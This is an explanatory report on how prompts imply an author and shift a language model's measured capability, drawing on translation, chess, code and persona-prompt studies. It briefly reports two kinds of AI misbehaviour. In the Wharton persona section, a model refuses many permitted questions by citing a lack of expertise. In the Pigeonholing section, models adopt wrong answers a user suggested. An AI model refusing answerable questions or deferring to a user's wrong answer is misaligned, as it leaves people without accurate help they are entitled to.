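# Language models write as the author the prompt implies: why measured capability depends on the prompt

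## What the claim says and where it came from

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Developers train these models on huge collections of human writing, and a model that predicts the writing well learns much of what the writers knew, including grammar, facts, arithmetic, and how to translate from French. But the collections include homework full of mistakes as well as research papers, and a model must predict both to do well.

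If a language model continues a text as the kind of writer the text implies, then a text that reads like the work of a weak writer will get weak work back, even from a model that could do better. A test score would then depend on the wording of the test as well as on the model, which would make it harder to find out what the model can do. The idea goes back to Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), and the forum writer janus developed it in 2022.

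### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training the model receives a passage up to some point and puts a probability on every token that might follow. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really followed becomes a little more likely. For a passage of tokens x₁ to x_T, training pushes down this quantity, the loss:

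loss = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

The right answer at each step is the next token in the source, so nobody has to mark anything as correct or incorrect. The formula doesn't reward truth, so if a page of a child's homework reads "7 × 8 = 54", training makes "54" more likely in contexts that look like that page. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

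A base model has had this training and no other. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a base model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Developers turn base models into today's chat assistants through post-training, a later stage that trains the text predictor to answer requests. The early arguments about implied authors concern base models.

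A prompt is the text that a person gives a model to continue or answer. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) sorted prompts by how many solved examples they contain in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt has none, a one-shot prompt has one, and a few-shot prompt has several. Their few-shot prompts typically had 10 to 100, the most that fitted into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could take in at once. The model's parameters stay fixed in all three cases. Brown and colleagues also required a zero-shot prompt to contain an instruction in plain language. Reynolds and McDonell tested prompts with neither examples nor an instruction and called those zero-shot too. This report uses their wider definition for convenience.

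### Learning a task, or recognising it

GPT-3 usually did better with examples than without, and the difference was very large on translation. BLEU, the standard score for translation, measures how much a machine's output overlaps with a human translation of the same text. It calculates the shares of the machine's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words that also occur in the human version, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the result if the output is too short. Scores range from 0 to 100, but good translations score well below 100 because most sentences have many acceptable translations and the human translator chose only one.

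Brown and colleagues reported that the full GPT-3 translated Romanian into English with a BLEU score of 19.9 when given no examples, 38.6 with one example and 39.5 with 64. One example nearly doubled the score, and 63 more added less than a point. A single pair of sentences is too little to learn Romanian from, so the model must have learned it in training. The training data contained enough foreign text to make this plausible. English made up 93% of the tokens, as the blog post *MT Weekly GPT 3* (2020) points out, but the rest still came to some 21 billion words.

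Many people took the title of the GPT-3 paper to mean that the model learns a task from the examples in its prompt. Reynolds and McDonell proposed instead that the examples mostly show the model which task the user wants, out of those it has already learned. They called this task location.

The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Brown and colleagues said their terms were neutral between the readings. They thought GPT-3 probably learned on the spot to unscramble words or use made-up ones, whereas translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining". Reynolds and McDonell were arguing against a common interpretation more than against what Brown and colleagues wrote. The ambiguity has lasted. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use "in-context learning" for cases where a model seems to pick up a new task from the prompt,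 although the term need not mean that. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still introduces it as learning to solve new problems from demonstrations.

### The translation experiment

If examples only help the model locate the task, a prompt that locates it another way should work as well without examples. Reynolds and McDonell tested this on French-to-English translation, using a standard test set from a 2014 translation workshop (WMT'14). They used Babbage and Curie, two smaller versions of GPT-3, and compared three ways of prompting them.

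OpenAI's own zero-shot prompt was a question that began "Q: What is the English translation of" and ended with "A:". Its prompts with examples left out the question and gave each sentence followed by an equals sign and the translation. The "simple colon" prompt had "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" alone on the next line. The last prompt introduced a French phrase and continued with "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:".

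| Prompt | Solved examples | BLEU, Babbage | BLEU, Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI format, reproduced | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI format, reproduced | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI format, reproduced | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the larger model, a format with two labels and a colon raised the zero-shot score from 18.7 to 33.3, which also beat OpenAI's format with ten examples. Adding ten examples to the colon format raised the score by only 0.1 points. This is the best evidence in the table for task location, because it shows that examples added little once the task was clear. A single example made the translations worse. Reynolds and McDonell found in the outputs that the model was treating the example and the new sentence as parts of one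 continuing story, so content from the example appeared in the translation of the new sentence.

Most of the headline gain came from making the task clear. The translator prompt is the only one of the three that describes a skilled writer, and its results are mixed. It scored 32.9 on Curie, slightly below the bare colon prompt, and 26.5 on Babbage, three points above it. Even those three points are hard to credit to the word "masterful", because the translator prompt is also a full sentence and states that a translation follows. Reynolds and McDonell did not run the cleaner test of keeping the sentence and replacing the masterful translator with a clumsy one.

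The failures support this. Reynolds and McDonell report that with OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, the model often did not attempt a translation. Instead, it wrote another French sentence, or blanks and underscores as if for a student to fill in. Such outputs score near zero on BLEU, so a low score can mean that a model translates badly or that it translates decently about half the time and does something else the rest of the time. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that the zero-shot and 64-shot scores would be close if these outputs were removed, but they did not test this.

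OpenAI's own Romanian figures may show the same effect. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 16.3 at 2.7 billion parameters, 8.3 at 6.7 billion, and 20.2 at 13 billion. With one example, the scores rose with model size, from 30.6 to 33.2 to 35.6. The middle model is unlikely to know half as much Romanian as the smaller one, so the scores without examples seem to reflect how often each model treated the prompt as a translation request more than how much Romanian it knew.

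The experiment is small, covering one task in one direction, which Reynolds and McDonell put down to limits of time and money. Parts of it are also shaky, since they only partly reproduced OpenAI's results. OpenAI had published a one-shot score of 31.4 for its 13-billion-parameter model. Reynolds and McDonell got 24.1 with Curie, which they took to be that model. They suggested that OpenAI had since changed its service or had used settings it did not report.

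The paper may also have had the models' sizes wrong. OpenAI had not stated them, and the paper inferred 6.7 billion parameters for Babbage and 13 billion for Curie. The research group EleutherAI later ran the models on four benchmarks and compared the results with the published ones. In its *gpt3 model sizes*, Babbage's results match those of the 1.3-billion model and Curie's match those of the 6.7-billion model. In the OpenAI forum thread *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, a user quotes an OpenAI list that gives nearly the same sizes. The smaller size might explain Babbage's poor result, but it does not explain Curie's, since OpenAI's one-shot score for the 6.7-billion model was 31.6, no lower than for the 13-billion one.

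The colon prompt without examples beat OpenAI's format with ten examples on Curie, but lost to it on Babbage, 23.5 to 25.1. No prompt on either model reached the scores OpenAI had published for 64 examples, 36.4 and 38.3. The table therefore supports a narrower but still important claim, that OpenAI's zero-shot figures greatly underestimated how well these models could translate without examples.

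### A superposition of authors

Reynolds and McDonell had a theory of why wording matters so much. The process that produced GPT-3's training text was people writing, so predicting the next token well means modelling what writers intend and what they know. Someone who wants to foresee how GPT-3 will continue a prompt should therefore ask how a person would continue it. They added a warning: there is no one person to ask about. The model's probabilities cover the ways *any* person might have continued the text, and they described GPT-3 as resembling a superposition of authors, a word from quantum physics for a system in several states at once. In symbols, with *a* standing for a possible author:

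p(continuation | prompt) = Σₐ p(a | prompt) × p(continuation | a, prompt)

The first factor is how well each author fits the prompt, and the second is what that author would write next. The formula describes the model's output and does not require the network to contain a list of authors. A vague prompt fits many authors, so the model's continuations may contradict one another across runs. Each new token becomes part of the text and narrows the range of authors who fit it. In the rest of this report, the implied author is the kind of writer who would most plausibly have produced the prompt and would write what follows.

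A good prompt therefore fits the continuation the user wants and makes unwanted ones implausible. The paper gives the example of "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. The most common failure is that the model adds another French sentence, which is a plausible continuation. Adding a line break after the French helps, as does changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English", which implies that there is only one sentence. Quotation marks also help, although a French passage can contain quotations of its own. Ending the prompt with the label "English:" works best because hardly any sensible document would continue in French after it. Reynolds and McDonell explain the success of long few-shot prompts in the same way: after dozens of solved examples, almost any continuation other than another solved example would be surprising.

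They also recommended prompts that use a familiar figure or situation instead of a list of requirements. If a user asks directly for thorough, simple explanations and frank correction, the model might write a comic dialogue in which the other speaker keeps telling the user they are wrong and grows more and more exasperated. A prompt framed as a conversation between a teacher and a student conveys the same qualities through the implied author instead of through instructions, and the model keeps to them more steadily.

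### Three effects of a prompt

A prompt can change a model's score by showing which task the user means, by implying who is writing, which affects how skilfully the model does the task, or by giving the model room to write out its working before it answers. People confuse these effects, but they need to be separated here because only the second bears directly on the argument about implied authors.

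Writing out the working helps because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If the answer has to be the next token, all the reasoning must fit into one pass through the network. If the model writes intermediate steps first, those steps become part of the text, and later passes can build on them. Reynolds and McDonell asked GPT-3 for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x*x, and added the line "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." GPT-3 wrote that f(f(3)) equals f(3*3), turned that into 3*3*3, and got 27. It then correctly noted that f(3) is 9, but still concluded that the answer was 27. The right answer is 81, because f(9) is 9 times 9.

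The prompt led the model to write out steps, but the steps contained a mistake. Writing out steps gives a model a chance to reason but doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is sound. The technique proved effective soon afterwards. *Dive into Deep Learning* traces it through two studies from 2022. One put worked solutions into few-shot prompts, an approach called chain-of-thought prompting, and the other got decent results by adding only "Let's think step by step".

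The 27 also shows how hard the effects are to tell apart. GPT-3 may have been unable to do the problem, or it may have been able to, but the text it was continuing looked like the work of a student who makes mistakes with nested functions, as many do. One output isn't enough to tell which. The translator prompt also mixes effects, because it names the task and describes the writer in one sentence. Similarly, "let's split it into steps" makes room for working and also sounds like a patient tutor. To isolate the effect of the implied author, an experiment has to hold the task and the room for working fixed and vary only who seems to be writing.

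### Simulator and simulacrum

janus gave this way of thinking its best-known vocabulary in Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay that appeared under the name of an AI safety company. A simulator, in the essay's sense, is the model itself: a fixed rule for extending text, which works the same way whatever the text is about. A simulacrum is something that appears in the text the rule produces, such as a character, a narrator or a person answering exam questions. janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics and simulacra to the things that move according to them. When a student fails a test, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not mastered the course, although those laws governed every stroke of the pen. The same laws would have carried a better student to a better mark. In the same way, janus argues, people see a model fail under one prompt and wrongly conclude that the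 model lacks the ability, a complaint that janus extended to ordinary benchmarks.

janus acknowledges a limit to the comparison. Physics contains no knowledge of chemistry or French, so a student has to supply it. A language model's parameters do hold knowledge, so ability does not belong to the simulacrum alone. janus writes that a predictive model can simulate agents of any degree of skill, "bounded above but not below by the model's power". No prompt can make a weak model write as a genius, but a strong model can write as a fool, because training pushes it to be realistic, which includes predicting people's mistakes.

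The word "simulacrum" also covers both the writer of a text and the characters in it, which are easy to confuse. In "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase", the translator is a character. The implied author is whoever would write such a sentence, who may well be a novelist with poor French. A persona prompt, which tells the model who it is ("You are a world-class physicist"), may likewise imply an author who lacks the skill it describes, because plenty of people write about brilliant physicists without knowing any physics.

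### The argument in four steps

A model's performance is its score under one particular prompt and set-up. Its capability is the best it can do on a task within a stated range of prompts, tools and further training. Elicitation is finding the prompt, tools or training that bring out that capability, and the elicitation gap is the difference between performance and capability.

Steps 1 and 2 below are claims about model behavior that experiments can test. Step 3 follows if they hold, but it can also be true without them, because a prompt that leaves the task unclear, or leaves the model no room to work through the problem, lowers a score too. The translation results are therefore good evidence for step 3 but weak evidence for step 2. Step 4 also assumes that testers can write a prompt that implies a competent author and that the model's work improves when they do.

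1. A model infers from the prompt what kind of author is writing.
2. It continues at that author's level of skill, and not at its own best.
3. A score under one prompt can therefore fall short of the model's capability.
4. An estimate of capability therefore requires a prompt that implies a competent author.

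## How a model infers an author and writes at that author's level

The first two steps of the argument are that a model infers from the prompt who is writing, and then writes about as well as that person would. The superposition formula makes this calculable by weighting what each possible author would write according to how likely that author is, given the prompt.

Suppose there are only two kinds of author. Experts answer a certain sort of question correctly 90% of the time, and novices 40%. If the prompt leaves a 20% chance that an expert is writing, the model's expected accuracy is

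0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50

A cue in the prompt changes the expected accuracy only if experts and novices use it at different rates. With starting odds of 1 to 4 on an expert, a technical term that experts use six times as often as novices raises the odds to 6 to 4. The chance of an expert is then 60%, and the expected accuracy is 70%. A cue that experts use 36 times as often would instead raise the odds to 9 to 1 and the accuracy to 85%. No cue can raise the accuracy above 90%.

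Answers already in the prompt are also cues about the author. Three correct answers raise the probability that the author is an expert from 20% to 74%, and the expected accuracy on the next question to 77%. Three wrong answers almost rule out an expert and lower the expected accuracy to 40%. Researchers can test the theory by putting someone's earlier work in the prompt, varying its quality, and checking whether the quality of the model's own work rises and falls with it.

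The calculation assumes that the program draws answers at random from the model's probabilities. Many tests take the most probable answer instead, so a model writing as a weak author can still score well. If the model puts 50% on the right answer to every question and spreads the rest over several wrong ones, its most probable answer is always right. A weak author lowers scores most on questions where novices tend to make the same mistake.

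### Learning who is writing without being told

Training data doesn't usually say how skilled or well informed each writer was, so a model has to infer this from the text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this in a simple case, an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles had one author and consisted of ten statements that author believed. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of the articles without author labels.

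When the network wrote articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author, which is close to the even split in the training data. Halfway through an article, a linear formula could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. This state also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas set it to the average over A-type articles before the network wrote anything, 89% of the output was A-type.

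The authors in this experiment differ in their beliefs, not their skill, and Andreas acknowledges that real language models infer authors less cleanly. Given a sentence in which the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, a version of GPT-3 repeated the sentence and then added that she always made it for the narrator as a child, a contradiction no coherent author would write. An implied author can know more than a character in the text, and the model handled this better in another example. It had a character who had never seen the demonstration expect a bowling ball to fall faster than a leaf in a vacuum, and then explained why the character was wrong.

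If models spend part of their training working out where a text comes from, giving them the source should speed up training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the website's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. It leaves the domain out for the last 10% so that the model also learns to work without it. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses did as well on average over nine tasks after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that such labels do help if they are fine-grained, and that a detailed topic label saved about 20 billion tokens.

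A web address narrows the likely author much more than a broad label does, so these results fit step 1. The evidence is indirect, though, because an address also indicates the subject and format.

### Skill in chess

Skill is easier to measure in chess than in prose because players have numerical ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models received only the written moves, one character at a time, without the rules or the players' ratings. Both learned to make legal moves more than 99% of the time.

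Karvonen then tried to estimate the players' skill from the models' activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. A linear formula distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy for the 16-layer model and 88.6% for the 8-layer one. The same method reached about 70% on networks with random parameters, so training accounts for only about 20 points of that accuracy.

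To test whether the models used this information, Karvonen averaged their activations over 2,000 high-skill games and over 2,000 low-skill games, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to a model's activations raises its estimate of the players' skill, and subtracting it lowers the estimate. The models then played 5,000 games in each condition against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. Some games began from the normal position and others after 20 random moves.

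| Model | Start of the game | Win rate, unedited | Skill estimate raised | Skill estimate lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers | Normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers | 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers | 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Lowering the estimate made the models play much worse. The edit probably didn't just damage the network, since over 98% of its moves were still legal and raising the estimate improved its play. From the normal position the improvement was small. Karvonen suggests that this is because the average game in the training data, at a rating of 1,690, was already above the models' own level, so they had little to gain from a stronger implied player.

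The games with random openings are the best evidence for step 2. Twenty random moves look like terrible play, and Karvonen's formula classed 99.4% of these games as low-skill. The larger model won only 16.7% of them. When Karvonen raised the skill estimate, it won 43.2%, which is halfway back to its normal win rate. The edit didn't teach the model any chess, so the model must have been playing below its ability. The other half of the loss may come from the positions, which are unlike most of the training data and may also put the model at a disadvantage.

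Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, examined what a network does differently when it plays at different strengths. The network, Maia-3, predicts human moves and receives the rating as an input. It doesn't have to infer the rating, so the study bears only on step 2. Litman removed the output of each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much each head, a component that passes information between squares, mattered to a move at ratings from 700 to 2500.

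For moves that attack the king and queen at once, the average depth of the computation increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network. One early head contributed about the same at every rating, while two later heads, which seem to deal with knight moves, contributed four to eight times as much at the highest rating as at the lowest. So when the network plays as a weak player, it seems to make less use of its later, specialised parts, rather than finding the best move and then deliberately choosing a worse one. Litman leaves open whether language models work in the same way.

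### Bugs in the prompt

OpenAI ran a comparable test on program code in 2021. It gave Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on public code, 158 short programming problems with tests to check the solutions. OpenAI's researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each of 30 of the problems. Before the problem Codex had to solve, the prompt showed it three other problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or none. The bugs were only in the solutions to other problems, so Codex could still solve its own problem correctly.

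Comparing Codex's code after good examples with its code after buggy ones comes close to isolating the effect of the implied author, because the task, the format and the room for working are the same. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with the size of the model. An instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with good ones, as the two-author calculation predicts, although examples also make the format clearer, which may explain part of the difference.

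The calculation can explain why the gap grew. A model's accuracy when writing as an expert rises with its ability, because a weak model can't write as an expert would. Its accuracy when writing as a novice depends on how often real novices are right, which doesn't change as models improve. A bad prompt therefore lowers a better model's accuracy by more. This trend may not continue in later models, however. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. They attributed the worse performance on one of the 11 winning tasks to imitation of bad patterns in the training data. On several of the winning tasks, the trend reversed in still larger models.

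Codex may have written worse code after a buggy prompt because the bugs made the prompt unlike its training data, rather than because it was imitating the prompt's author. Models often do worse on unfamiliar input. OpenAI's researchers thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because public code contains plenty of bad code and they had chosen common bugs, such as off-by-one errors and single-character mistakes, in programs that often ran without an error message. Their argument is reasonable, but they did not measure how unusual the prompts were.

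Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models prompts containing wrong worked examples and read off the answer each model would give if it stopped at an intermediate layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were right or wrong. After a certain layer, the two accuracies diverged sharply, and accuracy with wrong examples got progressively worse. This counts against the explanation that wrong examples simply confuse the model, since one would expect confusion to lower accuracy from the start. But Halawi and colleagues also found components in the late layers that copy false information from the earlier examples, and removing them reduced the harm from wrong examples. Copying is much simpler than estimating an author's skill, and it can lower a score in the same way.

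A bug does far more harm when it is inside the function that the model has to finish. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave four models the first part of a function with one operator reversed, such as a plus changed to a minus. Pass rates fell from 41.1–54.9% with the correct beginning to 0.5–3.1% with the bug. The models did better with no starting code than with the buggy code, passing 3.9–9.3% of the time.

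Imitation of a bad programmer explains little of this. Dinh and colleagues inspected the best model's failures by hand and found that in 90% of instances it continued as if the bug were not there. Its code would often have been correct had the beginning been bug-free, like the work of a competent programmer who had missed the bug. To succeed, the model had to detect the bug and work around it, which Codex never had to do.

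Models can also reproduce bugs when the prompt contains none. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, took 546 real defects from Java projects and gave seven models the code up to the faulty line. On average, each model completed the line correctly about 151 times and wrote a bug about 149 times. Of the bugs, 44.44% were identical to the original programmer's; for GPT-4o, 82.61% were. The projects are public, so the models may well have seen those lines in training. The models are predicting what people write, including their mistakes, but they don't need to judge from the prompt how good the programmer is to do this.

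### Mistakes in the history of newer models

The closest recent parallel to the Codex test is an addition task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as words came in turn by turn. They then altered the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. They scored each turn on whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an old error did not count against the model again.

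Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the record rose. The effect increased with model size, as it had with Codex. Sinha and colleagues suspect it comes from training on next-token prediction, since in ordinary text a record full of errors usually continues with more errors. But mistakes in the record did not affect thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Perhaps the reasoning lets a model recalculate instead of continuing the pattern, or perhaps careful working is itself a cue for a careful author; the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

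Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested a different kind of mistake, a wrong answer to the question the model has to solve. Either the user suggested the wrong answer or it appeared in the conversation as the assistant's own earlier reply. Such mistakes lowered the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38% on maths and 40% on coding, and the models often repeated the wrong answer. Each model had failed its coding problems at the first attempt, so the 40% figure describes problems at the edge of its ability.

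This shows that errors in the prompt still matter, but it is weak evidence about implied authors, because a model may adopt a suggested answer out of deference to the user, whatever the suggestion implies about the user's skill. Nam and colleagues also found that models settled on a correct suggested solution when other good solutions existed. This can be explained by a general tendency to repeat what is in the context, but not by a low estimate of the author's skill.

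### Whether human skill is a ceiling

In the essay for Conjecture, janus claimed that a model can simulate agents of any skill up to its own. This claim is part of janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis", named after an older idea in AI safety, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. janus's version therefore covers the simulated agents' goals as well as their skill.

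janus denied that the best human writer in the training data sets the upper limit on how well a language model can write, citing Decision Transformer, which was supposed to have learned excellent play from random moves. The example is weak, because when researchers trained Decision Transformer on purely random movements in simulated robot tasks, it got only 4% of the performance it reached with expert data.

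Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gave a better argument, which is that predicting a text can take more skill than its author had. The internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. Whoever compiled the list could start with the primes and multiply them, which is easy. A model that processes the list from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which is much harder. Similarly, scientists who write up their results only have to report what happened, while a model has to predict it. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level.

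The post also supports step 2 by comparing the model to an actress. An actress playing someone you know may guess exactly which mistakes that person would make, without being prone to them herself. Similarly, a model that continues bad code with more bad code may be predicting mistakes that it isn't prone to itself.

The post ends with the claim that GPTs are neither imitators nor simulators. Some readers objected that its argument covers only what training rewards, not what the trained model learns. For example, a model may never learn to factor large numbers, even if doing so would improve its score. This objection doesn't affect the narrower point that nothing in the training task limits a model to the level of the best human writer.

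Step 2 therefore needs rewording. The model's target is the text that the implied author would have produced, which can be better than the author could write unaided, because the author may have had the answer in advance, a laboratory, or a month to think. The model has to produce that text with its own abilities and may fall short. A prompt that implies a weak student can still lead the model to produce work well below its ability. The chess and Codex results are good evidence for this in models that answer at once. For models that reason first, the running-total experiment suggests that implying a weak author can have a much smaller effect, or none.

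## Whether calling the model an expert makes it more accurate

If a model does worse work when the prompt implies a weak writer, it might do better when the prompt implies an expert. People usually try this with a persona prompt, such as "You are a world-class Python developer". *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested such prompts to their users.

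### Early attempts with GPT-3

One early prompt for GPT-3, the Expert Generator, told a story about a machine that can simulate any expert, alive or dead, real or fictional. The narrator types in a question, GPT-3 fills in the name of the best person to answer it, and the narrator asks that person. GPT-3 chose Carl Sagan for "Why is the sky blue?", and the simulated Sagan gave the right answer, Rayleigh scattering. It chose the mathematician John von Neumann for the f(f(3)) problem, but the simulated von Neumann stared at the narrator in silence, even after the narrator asked again and said that a child could answer.

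This is quite a good continuation of the story. A novelist might have a genius respond to a trivial question with a stare, and could write the scene without knowing any mathematics. The prompt named an expert, but it wasn't the kind of text in which an expert's correct answer comes next, such as a worked solution in a textbook.

janus tried to supply the right kind of text for the task of sorting lists. The prompt posed as Python output, so the text to be continued seemed to come from a computer, which doesn't make sorting mistakes. A script by Aivean, in *Evaluate Codex accuracy on random list sorting task*, shows the style: its prompt opens like a page of documentation for Python's sort function. janus found that GPT-3 sorted better with the Python framing than with solved examples.

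The researcher Fabien Roger later repeated the test on davinci-002, a newer base model from OpenAI, using lists of ten items. The model sorted about 60% of the lists correctly with or without the Python framing. With 32 solved examples and no framing, it sorted about 25% correctly. So the examples lowered accuracy, as janus had found, but the framing didn't help. On Mixtral 8x7B, another base model, Roger found no meaningful difference between the prompts, and suggested that larger models may already perform as well as they can on such tasks without special prompting.

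One possible reason is that a plain sorting prompt already implies a competent author, since people rarely publish wrongly sorted lists. On Curie, the "masterful French translator" prompt also did no better than a prompt with just two labels and a colon.

### The Wharton experiment

Basil and colleagues at the Wharton School tested persona prompts on six post-trained models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score 65%. They also used 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt.

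One of the twelve prompts had no persona, eight named a world-class expert in a field such as physics or law, and three described someone who knows little: a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and "a 4-year-old toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

No expert persona reliably raised any model's accuracy on GPQA, even when the expert's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona. All five expert personas raised the accuracy of the sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the engineering expert raised it by 8.9 percentage points. Basil and colleagues suspect this is a quirk of that model, because Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gains.

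The personas with little knowledge often lowered accuracy. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA, and the toddler persona also lowered GPT-4o's. Across the whole study, the toddler persona lowered accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine. Unexpectedly, the young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on GPQA by 9.8 points, but with dozens of comparisons, this may be chance.

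Gemini 2.5 Flash also often refused to answer when the persona was an expert in the wrong field. It refused in an average of 10.56 out of 25 attempts per question, usually citing a lack of expertise. Its score under such a persona therefore partly measures how often it answers, and a tester who looked only at accuracy could mistake the refusals for a lack of knowledge.

The baseline in this comparison may already have implied a competent author. Basil and colleagues used GPQA's default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the question: "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." They list it as part of the general design and describe the baseline as having no specific variation, so it was presumably there in every condition, although they don't say so. If it was, the experiment shows that calling a very intelligent assistant a physicist adds little,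 but not what an expert persona would add to a prompt with no hint of competence.

### When an expert persona lowers accuracy

Earlier results on expert personas were mixed. *mimeo* (2026) recounts that role-play prompts sometimes improved performance by eliciting step-by-step reasoning, so the gain came from the extra working. GPT-4 also rated answers written under an elaborate expert identity above plain ones. But a study of 162 personas on four model families found that adding a persona did not reliably improve accuracy.

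Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that expert personas can reduce accuracy. They used MMLU, an older four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In their first comparison, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. They then tested five models with no persona, with an expert persona matched to the subject, and with all twelve of their personas, relevant or not.

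| Model | No persona | Average over 12 personas | Matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

The last two are small models trained on the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, so the loss also occurs in models that reason before answering.

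The matched expert persona lowered accuracy about as much as the average persona did. This suggests that the drop comes from adding a persona at all, and that the persona's level of skill matters little. Hu and colleagues offer one possible explanation, which is that persona text pushes a model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts.

With a matched expert persona, Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.8% on the social science questions, below the roughly 25% that guessing would score. It scored 77.3% without a persona, so some of the loss probably comes from answers that aren't in the form the scoring program expects, rather than from a loss of knowledge. All the models were also small, at 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less affected by a persona.

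The same personas improved other things. An expert persona raised scores for writing and for extracting information, and a "Safety Monitor" persona raised a model's refusal rate for harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. These are matters of style and conduct, which a persona can specify directly.

### Answers that read as more expert

Personas do clearly affect answers to open questions, which have no single right answer. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions with and without an expert role, and had another model grade the answers from 1 to 5. A general expert role raised the depth score from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered the clarity score from 4.90 to 4.72. The accuracy score barely changed, from 4.054 to 4.052.

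*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee et al., 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on real requests in which a user had assigned the model a role. Each request was tested with and without the role. One asked for code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, and its two versions differed only in the phrase "as a data scientist". Without the phrase, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. With it, the model dealt with the scarcity of septic patients in the data and warned that the usual fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury. The mark for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

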